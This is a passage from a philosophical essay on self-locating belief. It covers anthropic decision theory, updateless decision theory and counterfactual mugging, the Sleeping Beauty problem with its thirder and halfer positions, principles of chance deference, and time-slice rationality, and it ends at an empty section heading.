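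You also can't infer an agent's credence from the price it will pay. An agent following *causal decision theory* considers only what its act would cause, while one following *evidential decision theory* considers everything its act would be a sign of, including what its copies do. In Incubator, a causal agent with a credence of 2/3 in tails pays up to 2/3. An evidential agent that values the agents' total winnings pays the same with a credence of only 1/2, because it counts both purchases. With a credence of 2/3, that evidential agent would pay up to 4/5, and at any price above 2/3 the agents lose on average. The post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* still defends combining self-locating updates with evidential theory, and warns that people are too confident that it doesn't work.

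### Choosing before looking

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) applies the idea of linked choices to decisions in general, an approach now called *updateless decision theory*. It treats the agent as a procedure that takes memories and observations as input and returns an act. The world is a larger program that may run this procedure in several places. The procedure returns the same act wherever it gets the same input, so the agent considers the effects of that act in all those places at once and never has to work out which one it is in.

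McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a later version. The expected value of a policy $f$ is

$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where $U(E)$ is the value of a possible history $E$, and $M(f,E)$ is the probability of that history if the agent follows $f$. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected value and then does whatever it prescribes for the input it receives. It doesn't conditionalise on that input, or on the fact that it exists.

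Such an agent can still learn. In one of Dai's examples, it has to predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red balls and five white ones. The policy with the best expected score sets the probability of red to the proportion of red balls left, as conditionalising would. The two methods lead to different choices in *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks you for $100. After tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. If you conditionalise on heads, paying just loses you $100. But if the predictor is always right, the policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950.

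According to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), self-locating credences can't always lead a causal agent to the best policy. If other agents' behaviour can change abruptly with small changes in the agent's policy, there is a problem for which no theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions can recover the best policy. One of these conditions is that the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist.

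### A maker that predicts the agent's choice

An agent's policy can affect whether it exists. In the post *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a god called Prometheus looks through designs for people and creates only those he predicts will take one box in a later choice. You are one of the people he created, and you now face that choice. Each of two boxes holds $100, and you can take one or both. Taking both gets you an extra $100 and has no other effect.

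Suppose Prometheus's predictions are right 99% of the time, and existing is worth $v$ dollars to you, where $v$ is positive. A policy of taking one box has an expected value of $0.99(v+100)$, and a policy of taking both has an expected value of $0.01(v+200)$, so an updateless agent takes one box. One commenter made the choice harder by supposing that Prometheus creates only people who would horribly mutilate themselves rather than accept a million dollars. The commenter would take the million, since he already knows he exists. An updateless agent would choose mutilation if it valued existing enough.

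The post then replaces Prometheus with natural selection. This seems to commit an updateless agent to having as many children as it can, and the post asks readers to refute that conclusion. Several readers replied that evolution doesn't predict anyone's choices and only preserves what worked for their ancestors. This is a good reply about evolution, but it doesn't apply to a maker that can predict what an agent will choose.

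In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives a similar case against a close relative of the updateless theory, one that tells agents to consider what would happen if the theory itself recommended each act. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. A man who considered only the effects of his own act would have a much better life. Schwarz grants that an engineer might build an agent whose policy does well over its lifetime, but he doesn't think this makes each of the agent's choices rational.

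Conditionalising on one's existence can also go wrong when a maker decides whether to create an agent by predicting what it will do. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a distant town floods. The maker creates the agent if the town is safe and the maker predicts that the agent will press a painful button, or if the town floods and the maker predicts that the agent won't press. An evidential agent that conditionalises on existing will think that if it presses, the town is almost certainly safe, so it presses. But the town has a 1/2 chance of flooding under either policy, and pressing only causes pain, so an updateless agent doesn't press.

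### Which prior?

An agent that starts with installed knowledge could choose a policy using more than one set of probabilities. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, a machine makes the agent after the coin has landed heads and installs knowledge of that result. The best policy is to refuse if the agent uses its starting credences, which make heads certain, but to pay if it uses an ur-prior that gives heads a probability of 1/2.

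The usual motivation for the updateless theory doesn't settle this. The wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential agents refuse to pay when the predictor asks them, although they would have agreed beforehand to pay. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends thinking of such choices as cooperating with one's past self. But a newly started agent has no past self, and nobody could have asked it beforehand.

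A comment on Dai's post suggests that the agent should do what its creator would want. The agent would imagine that its creator had listed the best act for every possible input, and then look up the act for the input it received. But the answer depends on what the creator knew. The agent should pay if the creator wrote the program before the toss, but refuse if the creator already knew the coin had landed heads, even if the agent's own evidence is the same in both cases. The creator's goals may also differ from the agent's.

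Using the ur-prior avoids that dependence but makes it unclear how much the agent should ignore. The agent's maker could build in knowledge of arithmetic as well as information about a coin. If the predictor used a distant digit of π instead of a coin, the agent would have to choose its policy as if it didn't know that digit. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* cites a draft by Martín Soto on how ignoring logical knowledge in this way seems impossible. Schwarz likewise complains that we have no good model of what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true.

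### What should the agent expect?

A policy doesn't answer every question an agent in the dark may have. The agent may have nothing to decide and only want to know what number to expect when the lights come on, or how worried to be when it hears that cell 2 is about to get very cold.

*The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that we may need self-locating beliefs for much more than this. On the many-worlds theory, nearly all our beliefs except those about fundamental physics are about where we are among the branches. Science also seems to need objective probabilities, such as a neutron's 50% chance of decaying in the next 608 seconds. If many-worlds is true and we may divide our credence among branches however we like, nothing requires us to be 50% confident that we will see the neutron decay in that time.

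*Against Many Worlds* (2026) treats this as a problem for the many-worlds theory. It argues that nobody can derive the required probabilities from the structure of the physical world, and that principles about credence are meaningful only if we specify an epistemic goal they serve. On Adlam's view, the neutron is not a problem if there is only one branch, because a physical process determines the result and the uncertainty is at most superficial.

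Armstrong replies that "I expect to see" is hard to distinguish from "I expect someone exactly identical to me to see". He adds that being right half the time could mean in half of all guesses or in half of all runs, and that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about duplication because our ancestors never faced it. This is a good reply about the coin, where the two counts differ, but it is less convincing once the agent knows the coin landed tails. If both agents then guess "cell 1", one of them is right in every run, so half the guesses are always right.

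Adlam could answer that counting both agents' guesses equally is already a decision about whose accuracy matters. But an agent that is afraid of the cold wants to know how likely it is to be cold, not how to make a group's guesses as accurate as possible. Neither a policy nor a caring measure provides that probability.

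## Sleeping Beauty and known chances

Known chances look like a better source of probabilities for an agent that wants to know what to expect. If you know a coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet, it seems obvious that your credence in heads should be 1/2. The Sleeping Beauty problem shows that this claim conflicts with others that seem just as obvious, and some philosophers have rejected it.

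### The problem and where it came from

Beauty wakes only on Monday if a fair coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, with a drug making her forget the first waking. The researchers tell her this on Sunday before putting her to sleep. When she wakes on Monday, not knowing which day it is, how confident should she be that the coin lands heads?

Stalnaker gave the problem its name. He had learned of such cases from unpublished work by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, in whose version the subject is woken every day for many days after one result, and on a single random day after the other. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein included the problem in a 1997 paper on decisions with imperfect memory, where they gave reasons for two different answers and endorsed neither. Elga (2000) brought it to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the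 Sleeping Beauty problem* and argued for 1/3. He points out that the drug doesn't have to exist, because only Beauty's belief in the story matters.

The possibilities match those in Incubator, with days instead of cells. H1 is heads and Monday, T1 is tails and Monday, and T2 is tails and Tuesday. But Beauty already existed on Sunday, when her credence in heads was 1/2. Also, the researchers don't need the result of the coin toss until Monday night.

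### Elga's argument for 1/3

Suppose someone tells Beauty, when she wakes, that the coin landed tails. She then knows that she is at T1 or T2. The two feel exactly alike to her and belong to the same possible world, so Elga thinks she should find them equally likely. If she would reach that credence by conditionalising, she must already give T1 and T2 equal credence before she learns the result.

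Now suppose that someone tells her instead that it is Monday. The researchers could toss the coin before they first wake her or wait until Monday night, and Elga assumes that their choice makes no difference to what she should think on waking. So let them wait. Her credence in heads, once she knows it is Monday, is then her credence that a fair coin will land heads when somebody tosses it that night, and this should be 1/2. By conditionalisation again, she must already give H1 and T1 equal credence. Therefore

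$$P(H1)=P(T1)=P(T2)=\tfrac13$$

Elga also mentions that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. His argument doesn't rely on this, so someone who answers 1/2 can't rebut it by pointing out that the coin would land heads in about half of the *experiments*.

It is strange that Beauty's credence falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because on waking she learns nothing that rules out either result. Elga's explanation is that the date has become relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, and her overall credence averages the two:

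$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac12+\tfrac13\times 0=\tfrac13$$

She could have predicted this fall on Sunday, so Elga's answer violates Reflection.

The step about tails uses a principle of indifference, but the argument works without it. Thomas applies the coin's chance both when Beauty learns that it is Monday and when she learns only that she is at H1 or T2, which gives 1/3, as in Incubator. If Beauty has any credence above zero that it is Tuesday, the step about Monday alone brings her credence in heads below 1/2.

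Dorr (2008), in *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief*, reaches that weaker conclusion without mentioning chance. He proposes a symmetric constraint on an agent's credences on two days. On Monday, Beauty's credence in heads, given that yesterday was the Sunday she remembers, should equal the credence in heads she had on Sunday, given what she would experience on Monday. That Sunday credence is 1/2, since she would wake on Monday either way. So her credence in heads given that it is Monday is also 1/2, and her unconditional credence in heads on waking must be lower.

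### Lewis's answer of 1/2

In a 2001 reply to Elga, Lewis argued that only new and relevant evidence should change Beauty's credence in heads, and that waking up gives her none, since she always knew she would wake. Her credence therefore stays at 1/2. He agreed that T1 and T2 are equally likely, so each gets 1/4. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2, and her credence in heads rises to 2/3. The self-sampling rule gives the same result when an agent in Incubator sees a 1.

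This is her credence about a coin that may not have been tossed yet. Lewis accepted the result. His rule for matching credences to known chances, the *Principal Principle*, makes an exception for *inadmissible* evidence, such as having seen how the coin landed. He held that Beauty also gets inadmissible evidence when she learns it is Monday, because she learns something about the future, namely that she isn't in it yet.

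Thomas finds it hard to justify this exception independently or to fit it into a systematic account of admissible evidence. On Sunday, Beauty also knows what day it is and therefore that she isn't yet in the future, but nobody thinks this stops her from giving heads a credence of 1/2. A defender of Lewis can answer that knowing it is Monday rules out a position she might otherwise have occupied in the tails world, whereas knowing it is Sunday doesn't. This difference is real, but it supports 2/3 only if her credence in heads was 1/2 before she learned the date.

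Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, tries to show that Lewis's premises don't support 1/2 even then. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands, and can reason in it. Her state while dreaming doesn't depend on the coin, so on Lewis's view her credence in heads should still be 1/2. But she doesn't know what day it is, so part of this 1/2 belongs to a fourth possibility, H2, where the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. Let $x$ be her credence in H1, which is therefore less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out H2, and her credence in heads becomes

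$$\frac{x}{x+1/2}<\frac12$$

If the day and the coin are independent while she dreams, and each day is equally likely, $x$ is 1/4 and the answer is 1/3.

Lewis's defenders can object that the original Beauty doesn't dream. In her case nobody occupies H2, so there is no earlier moment at which she could have given it any credence. The same dispute arises over Olum's volunteers and Adelstein's eggs. Ackermans thinks the objection requires giving up the view that only evidence determines which credences are permissible. The objection also makes the answer of 1/2 depend, surprisingly, on whether Beauty dreams. Under the self-sampling rule, if dreaming and waking moments all count, the heads world contains three moments and the tails world four, so a Beauty who dreams should have a credence of 2/5 in heads when she wakes.

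### Who rejects what

*Double halfers* hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. They agree with Lewis about her credence on waking and with Elga about her credence when she knows the coin is still untossed, so they have to deny that her new credence should equal her old credence conditional on its being Monday. Meacham's compartmentalised rule gives these answers, and so does Bostrom's hybrid model, in which the reference class changes when Beauty learns the day. Bostrom says his model only appears to violate conditionalisation.

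Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, identifies another position, which he calls *steadfast halfing*. On this view, Beauty knew on Sunday that she would next wake on Monday, so when she wakes, she should be certain that it is Monday and keep her credence of 1/2 in heads.

| Position | Heads on waking | Heads on learning it is Monday | What it rejects in Elga's argument |
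|---|---|---|---|
| Elga (*thirder*) | 1/3 | 1/2 | nothing |
| Lewis (*Lewisian halfer*) | 1/2 | 2/3 | that a known chance of 1/2 settles her credence about the untossed coin |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | that she should conditionalise on its being Monday |
| Steadfast halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | that T1 and T2 are equally likely |

According to Ackermans, most published positions are thirder. Double halfing avoids both Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads and a fall in Beauty's credence when she has learned nothing that rules out either result. But if Beauty doesn't know what day it is, double halfing still gives her an odd credence about the untossed coin.

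### A coin in Beauty's hand

In Titelbaum's version, the researchers also toss a fair coin on Tuesday night, which has no effect on Beauty. When she wakes, not knowing the day, how confident should she be that *today's* coin will land heads?

Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, sets out the calculation. If Monday's coin lands heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday, so today's coin is Monday's and it lands heads. A double halfer gives this a credence of 1/2. There is also a chance of 1/4 that Monday's coin lands tails and Tuesday's lands heads, in which case today's coin lands heads if it is Tuesday. Beauty's credence that today's coin will land heads must therefore be more than 1/2. If she divides her credence in that case equally between the two days, it is

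$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=\tfrac58$$

Titelbaum asks us to imagine that the researchers give Beauty the coin and let her toss it herself. The coin is fair and the toss can't affect her present condition, but halfers have to say she should think it will probably land heads. A thirder's credence in heads is 1/2, the sum of 1/3 from H1 and half of the 1/3 assigned to T2.

Joel Pust, a halfer himself, accepts the calculation but thinks thirders face a similar difficulty. The chance that any given toss lands heads is 1/2, so it seems Beauty should give today's toss 1/2. But the chance that an experiment has just one toss on a waking day, and that it lands heads, is also 1/2. If she uses that chance, she gets the double halfer's answer. Both sides therefore have to disregard one of the chances she knows.

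Ackermans replies that thirders can explain why they disregard the second. Beauty knows she is awake today, so she knows that either Monday's coin landed tails or it is Monday. Unless she was already certain of this, learning it should raise her credence that Monday's coin landed tails. It doesn't affect her credence about today's coin in the same way. Pust has argued elsewhere that nobody can conditionalise on a fact about what is true *today*. Ackermans answers that we only need to compare what the evidence supports with and without that fact, and nobody has to move from one body of evidence to the other.

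An example in Thomas might help a double halfer. Suzy is about to toss a fair coin, and she uses the name "Topper" for whichever side will come up. If the coin will land heads, Topper is heads, and the chance that Topper comes up is 1/2. But Suzy is certain that Topper will come up, because of how she introduced the name. So a known chance doesn't fix a credence when the believer picks something out in a way that depends on the result. "Today's coin" might be a bit like "Topper", since whether Beauty is awake on Tuesday depends on Monday's toss. However, whichever day it is, today's result hasn't affected anything yet, so it can't have helped determine which coin she is holding. The comparison makes the double halfer's position coherent, but it doesn't make 5/8 easier to believe.

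### Two ways to follow a chance

Elga and Lewis both let the coin's chance fix a probability of 1/2, but they apply it at different points. Dogramaci and colleagues distinguish two principles:

- **Ur-prior chance deference.** Before any evidence, the probabilities of worlds that differ in how a chance process turns out should match the chances. For a fair coin, $\Pr(\text{heads})=\Pr(\text{tails})$.
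- **Deference to future chance.** Suppose several worlds share the same history up to some point, and that history includes the set-up of a chance process but not its result. Given that one is in a particular part of that shared history, and that a result has chance $x$, the ur-prior should give the result probability $x$. If the toss is on Monday night, $\Pr(\text{heads}\mid\text{Monday})=\Pr(\text{tails}\mid\text{Monday})$.

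The principle about the future also applies to Incubator if the machine makes the agent in cell 1 first and tosses the coin later to decide whether to make another. If the lights come on before the toss, the agent sees that it is in cell 1 and knows that the coin is still to be tossed. It should then be 2/3 confident of heads under the self-sampling rule and 1/2 confident under the self-indication rule.

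The two principles conflict only if the centres that Beauty might occupy take up all of each world's probability. Deference to future chance makes H1 and T1 equally probable. If there are no other centres, giving any probability to T2, which is also in the tails world, makes tails more probable than heads before there is any evidence. Dogramaci and colleagues use the null centre to avoid this. As in Incubator, H1, T1, T2 and the heads world's null centre can each have 1/4, which gives heads and tails 1/2 each. They could also give each waking 1/6, with 2/6 on the null centre for heads and 1/6 on the one for tails. The null centre only has to be more probable given heads than given tails.

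### Counting Sunday

The self-sampling rule leaves no probability for null centres in worlds that contain people, so it can't keep both principles here. With only the wakings counted, it gives Lewis's numbers. But Beauty was also around on Sunday. Dogramaci and colleagues add one Sunday centre to each world and suppose that Beauty sees red on Sunday and green whenever she wakes afterwards. The heads world then has two centres with 1/4 each, and the tails world has three with 1/6 each. When she sees green, her credence in tails is

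$$\frac{2/6}{1/4+2/6}=\frac47$$

Her credence in heads when she wakes is therefore 3/7, not 1/2. When she sees red on Sunday, her credence in heads is

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/6}=\frac35$$

Lewis's position is hard to derive from the self-sampling rule. Lewis argued that Beauty should wake with a credence of 1/2 because that was her credence on Sunday, but the rule doesn't give her 1/2 on Sunday either. To get his numbers, she would have to leave Sunday out of the reference class when she wakes, although it is part of her life.

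Adding people outside the experiment moves her credence in tails further towards 2/3, just as it raised the price Armstrong's average-valuing agents would pay for a ticket. If each world contains $k$ centres besides the wakings, her credence in heads once she learns that it is Monday is $(k+2)/(2k+3)$, which falls from 2/3 towards 1/2 as $k$ grows. Dogramaci and colleagues report that defenders of the rule sometimes use this to argue that one extra waking hardly matters in a world with billions of people, so the rule's credences will nearly match the chances of future events. This defence works for ordinary coin tosses, but not when the toss decides how many billions of people there will be, as in the story of Adam and Eve, and those are the cases that make people doubt the rule.

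### Why "I" and "someone" come apart

An ur-prior that follows both chance principles has to treat facts about oneself as evidence in a way that it does not treat facts about *someone*. To show this, Dogramaci and colleagues define two conditions that such an ur-prior might have been expected to meet. *Existence irrelevance* is the condition that "I exist" bears on what the world is like exactly as "somebody exists" does. *Evidence irrelevance* is the same condition for "I have this evidence" and "somebody has this evidence". They also assume *regularity*, the condition that every centre has a probability above zero.

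The Sleeping Beauty problem itself refutes existence irrelevance, if we count only the wakings and put the toss on Monday night:

1. By ur-prior chance deference, the heads and tails worlds have a probability of 1/2 each.
2. By deference to future chance, H1 and T1 have the same probability. Call it $m$.
3. By regularity, T2 has some probability $t$ above zero.
4. So the probability that the coin lands heads and I exist is $m$, while the probability that it lands tails and I exist is $m+t$.
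5. "I exist" therefore favours tails. "Somebody exists" is true in both worlds, so it leaves heads at 1/2.

Nothing in these steps requires T1 and T2 to be equally probable.

A second example refutes evidence irrelevance. Someone sees green on Monday, and a fair coin is tossed that night. After heads, one person sees green on Tuesday and another sees red on Wednesday. After tails, the people on Tuesday and Wednesday both see red. Deference to future chance again gives the two Monday centres the same probability, $m$. In the tails world, only the Monday person sees green, so the probability that the coin lands tails and I see green is $m$. In the heads world, I might also be the person who sees green on Tuesday, so the probability that the coin lands heads and I see green is more than $m$. "I see green" therefore favours heads, but "somebody sees green" is true either way and favours neither.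 Both worlds have three centres, so this result does not depend on one world having more people.

Giving up just one of the chance principles doesn't make it possible to keep both irrelevance claims. Suppose one world contains only a person who sees red, and another contains a person who sees red and a person who sees blue. If existence irrelevance holds, the total share of a world's probability that goes to its people is the same in both worlds. The person who sees red has all of this share in the first world but only part of it in the second, because regularity requires the person who sees blue to have some. So "I see red" favours the first world, although somebody sees red in both. This means no ur-prior that satisfies regularity can satisfy both irrelevance claims, however it treats chances. The self-sampling rule keeps existence irrelevance, the compartmentalised rule keeps evidence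 irrelevance when agents can tell what their evidence is, and the self-indication rule keeps neither.

One could give up regularity instead. An ur-prior with 1/2 on H1, 1/2 on T1 and 0 on T2 satisfies both chance principles and makes "I exist" irrelevant to the coin. It also gives the steadfast halfer's credences on Monday. But an agent with this ur-prior who wakes on Tuesday will be certain that it is Monday, and conditionalising can never correct her.

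### Certain of existing, and still at 1/3

The five steps above depend on ur-prior chance deference. Dogramaci and colleagues show that without it, an ur-prior can assign probability 1 to "I exist" and still give the thirder's answers. They start with the self-indication rule's ur-prior, conditionalise it on "I exist", and treat the result as a new ur-prior. The null centres then have probability 0, and each of Beauty's three possible wakings has probability 1/3.

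The same ur-prior can be described without the null centre. Let $\text{ch}(w)$ be the chance of world $w$, and let $n(w)$ be the number of centres in it. Weight each world by its population from the start, so that

$$\Pr(w)=\frac{\text{ch}(w)\,n(w)}{\sum_v \text{ch}(v)\,n(v)}$$

Then divide each world's probability equally among its centres, as the self-sampling rule does. The $n(w)$ cancels, and each centre's probability is proportional to the chance of its world. Here is how it compares with the other two ur-priors when only the wakings count:

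| | Self-sampling with worlds weighted by chance | Self-indication | Self-sampling with worlds weighted by chance and population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and one doesn't exist | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| H1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| T1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| T2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads before any evidence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads on waking | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Heads on learning it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

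An agent with the ur-prior in the last column learns nothing about the coin from its own existence, because that prior includes no possibility in which it doesn't exist. It still gives heads 1/3, because that was its prior for heads. Worlds without any people need separate treatment, since weighting them by population would give them a prior of zero. Dogramaci and colleagues suggest conditionalising on "I exist if anyone does" instead. With the three cards from earlier, this gives the Zero card 2/5 and each of the three possible people 1/5.

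So whether an agent's existence was certain from the start doesn't decide between 1/2 and 1/3. Bostrom's point that nobody could learn of their own nonexistence supports, at most, the zeros in the table's first row, and two of the three columns have a zero there. To reach 1/2, he must also assume that the coin's chance fixes the probability of each world for an agent who doesn't yet know which centre is theirs. Thirders can agree with Thomas that one's existence may be certain a priori and carry no evidential weight. They don't have to claim that they might never have existed, or imagine possible people waiting to be created.

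It seems odd for an ur-prior to give a fair coin a 1/3 probability of landing heads. Dogramaci and colleagues admit that such priors may look shocking, but they suggest that deference to future chance may be the principle that matters, because it gives agents sensible credences about coming tosses once they have conditionalised on their evidence. This seems right for a newly started agent, which will never be without evidence but may well have to predict a toss. Dogramaci and colleagues don't settle whether the choice between the last two columns is a matter of notation, whether ur-priors should match the chances, or whether ur-priors should represent how unlikely it was that any particular possible person would exist.

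The argument from future tosses supports weighting by population only when a chance process determines how many centres there are. It gives no way to compare two theories when no chance process decides which is true, as in the Presumptuous Philosopher. Someone could therefore weight the outcomes of a coin toss by population and give the philosopher's two theories equal credence, much as Azhar and colleagues do. Deference to future chance gives at least one reason for this difference in treatment, which looked odd when an agent knew no more about a coin than about a constant of nature. Nobody is ever waiting for chance to settle a constant of nature, as they might wait for a coin toss.

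## Whether beliefs held before a memory loss still bind

When Beauty wakes, she remembers that her credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday. An agent in Incubator has no earlier credence to remember. If Beauty's old credence still limits what she may believe now, the two cases may need different answers even if their evidence is alike. If it doesn't, waking after a memory loss is much like starting for the first time.

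### The time-slice view

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* sets out the *time-slice view*, on which what you should believe at a moment doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times. Sunday's credence therefore doesn't by itself constrain what you should believe later. Your opinions about your own past and future beliefs count in the same way as your opinions about other people's beliefs. The past can still affect what you should believe now through what you remember of it.

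Hedden's main argument is about personal identity. In his example, a teletransporter scans a woman in New York, vaporises her body, and builds one duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as both, as one of them, or not at all. Under conditionalisation, the duplicate in Los Angeles should update the woman's old credences only if the duplicate *is* the woman. Otherwise it is as if the duplicate had just come into existence. Hedden finds it absurd that we should have to settle this before deciding what the duplicate ought to believe about, say, quantum mechanics, because he thinks we only need to know her evidence.

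Hedden also uses a case from Frank Arntzenius in which a fair coin decides whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, the guardians replace your memories of the journey with memories of mountains as you arrive, but they leave your memory alone if you go by the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains and, seeing them on the way, are certain of your route. You learn nothing new about the route when you arrive, so under conditionalisation you should stay certain. Hedden thinks your credence that you came by the mountains should drop to 1/2, since you would have these memories either way.

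Hedden replaces conditionalisation with a rule that applies separately to each moment. At any moment, your credence in a claim should be its probability under the one rational prior, given the total evidence you have then. This is ur-prior conditionalisation with the added assumption that only one ur-prior is rational. Hedden needs something like that assumption because of cases like that of Frank, his example of a physicist who switches to a different interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. If many ur-priors were rational, Frank could be rational at every moment by changing his ur-prior each time he switched.

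The rule is attractive here because it works as well for an agent's first moment as for any other. But how it applies depends on what counts as evidence. If Frank's beliefs are part of his evidence, his evidence changes whenever he changes his mind, and the rule no longer explains what is wrong with him.

### Norms for reasoning and for changing one's mind

Podgorski (2016) raises that objection in *A Reply to the Synchronist*. He grants that your present mental state settles what you should believe at a given moment, but denies that rationality is therefore only about moments. An arrow in flight moves even though it doesn't move at any single instant. Reasoning also takes time, and he thinks some norms apply to the process.

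Suppose your friend Minnie habitually lies about her plans, but is too superstitious to break a promise made on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to your party. You start to form the belief that she will come. At the exact instant you finish, you forget the date, so your evidence now supports believing that she won't. Podgorski thinks you formed your belief rationally, even though your evidence never supported it while you held it.

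Podgorski's argument about reasoning is convincing, but it doesn't help anyone who wants Sunday's credence to constrain Monday's. That is because the Sleeping Beauty problem asks what credence she should have at a moment, and Podgorski is willing to leave that question to the time-slice view.

Schwarz (2025) makes a stronger claim in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*. He says that conditionalisation is a norm for how a state of belief should change, so the believer doesn't need access to the earlier state. Conditionalisation is not advice to someone who looks up her old credences and wonders whether to use them. Without some such norm, he argues, we couldn't say what you should believe after watching someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out. Hedden can answer that you remember the two apples, and that your memory is part of your present evidence.

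The two views give different answers when your evidence gets worse but your memory stays intact. Suppose you spend a week building a duplicate of your brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. It has all your apparent memories. If you and the duplicate have the same evidence, and positions with the same evidence are equally probable, you should be only 50% confident that you are not the brain in the vat. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident. You knew all week that you would have a duplicate on Friday, and you never took that as a reason to doubt who you were. He adds that nothing in the case forces you to lose this knowledge, whereas the guardians of Shangri-La might.

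The duplicate starts up equally confident, and it is wrong. Schwarz assumes that the duplicate doesn't count as a continuation of you. If that's right, it has no earlier beliefs of its own to preserve.

### The shifting rule

Anyone who wants norms over time needs a better rule than conditionalisation, which can't even deal with a clock. Meacham and Schwarz came up with the same repair, as Schwarz, in *Dynamic rationality*, recalls. Before conditionalising, you shift each possibility forward to the time when the update is complete:

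$$cr_2(A)=cr_1(A^+\mid E^+)$$

Here $A^+$ is the claim that $A$ will be true after the update, and $E^+$ is the claim that your new evidence $E$ will be true then.

Say a clock reads 9:00. You are 80% confident that it is right and 20% confident that it is ten minutes slow, which would make it 9:10. Five minutes later a bus goes by. You know that a bus always passes at 9:15, and that on half of all days one also passes at 9:05. Shifting your credences forward gives 0.8 to 9:05 and 0.2 to 9:15. Conditionalising on the bus then gives 9:05 a credence of

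$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times1}=\frac23$$

Ordinary conditionalisation can't lead you to believe that it might now be 9:05 or 9:15. When you looked at the clock, you were certain that it was neither, and the rule never raises a credence from zero.

The shifting rule assumes that each possibility you start with leads to exactly one later state of belief, which is true of people watching clocks but perhaps not of Beauty.

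### Beauty's fallback norm

If Beauty follows the shifting rule from Sunday to Monday, she becomes a steadfast halfer: she is certain that it is Monday and still assigns heads a probability of 1/2. But if the coin lands tails, the researchers will put her back into the same state on Tuesday, and she will again be certain that it is Monday.

In his paper on Beauty, Schwarz argues that she therefore needs a *fallback norm*, a norm for people who can't be sure of meeting the ideal one. If the coin lands tails, she will lose what she knew on Monday, so the way of updating she adopts on Sunday will determine her beliefs on both Monday and Tuesday. She should take both days into account and be unsure which day it is.

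Schwarz argues that the right norm for Beauty can't depend on a coin toss whose result she doesn't know. She therefore shouldn't follow the ideal rule when the coin lands heads, even though nobody interferes with her in that case. If the norm could depend on the toss, the best update after heads would be to wake up certain of heads, and she would be right only by luck.

He then gives the single waking after heads as much weight as the two wakings after tails combined. Beauty then has a credence of 1/2 in heads when she wakes, and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, as Lewis said. If every waking counted fully, her credence in heads when she wakes would be 1/3.

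Schwarz also accepts that Beauty's evidence supports a credence of 1/3 in heads. Given what she knows about the experiment, the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday are equally probable, and being awake rules out only heads and Tuesday. So he thinks the right answer depends on whether there are norms for how beliefs should change over time. If there are, Beauty should keep her credence of 1/2, but if rational belief only has to match present evidence, it should be 1/3. He suspects that much of the long disagreement about Beauty is about whether such norms exist.

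This fits Lewis, who reasoned forward from Sunday, but not Dorr. Dorr's constraint also links Beauty's credences on Sunday and Monday, yet it puts her credence in heads below 1/2.

The derivation of 1/2 is also fragile. Ackermans shows that Schwarz's weighting depends on when the researchers erase Beauty's memory. If they erase her memory of Monday only after tails, as in Schwarz's version, the weighting gives heads 1/2. In Lewis's version they erase it however the coin lands, and the weighting gives 1/3. In Elga's they also erase her memory of Tuesday, if she woke that day, and the weighting gives 3/7. The results differ because a Beauty who wakes on Wednesday with no memory of the experiment also updates directly from Sunday, so Wednesday gets some of the weight. It is hard to believe that what Beauty remembers on Wednesday should affect her credence on Monday. Ackermans suggests averaging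 only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all three versions.

When Beauty wakes on Wednesday, after the experiment is over, her credence in heads should presumably be 1/2. Thirders therefore have to explain why it falls to 1/3 during the experiment and then recovers, a puzzle that Schwarz, in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, credits to Kenny Easwaran. Schwarz's own account seems to imply 2/3. If the coin landed tails, the researchers erase Beauty's Monday beliefs, so she carries none of them forward. If waking on Wednesday therefore rules out that she was at T1 (tails, Monday) when she was last awake, only H1 (heads, Monday) and T2 (tails, Tuesday) remain, with weights of 1/2 and 1/4. Schwarz resists this conclusion, arguing that the Beauty of Monday doesn't die when she loses her memory, but he isn't sure how to derive 1/2 if Beauty follows causal decision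 theory.

### Builes on time-slicers and double halfing

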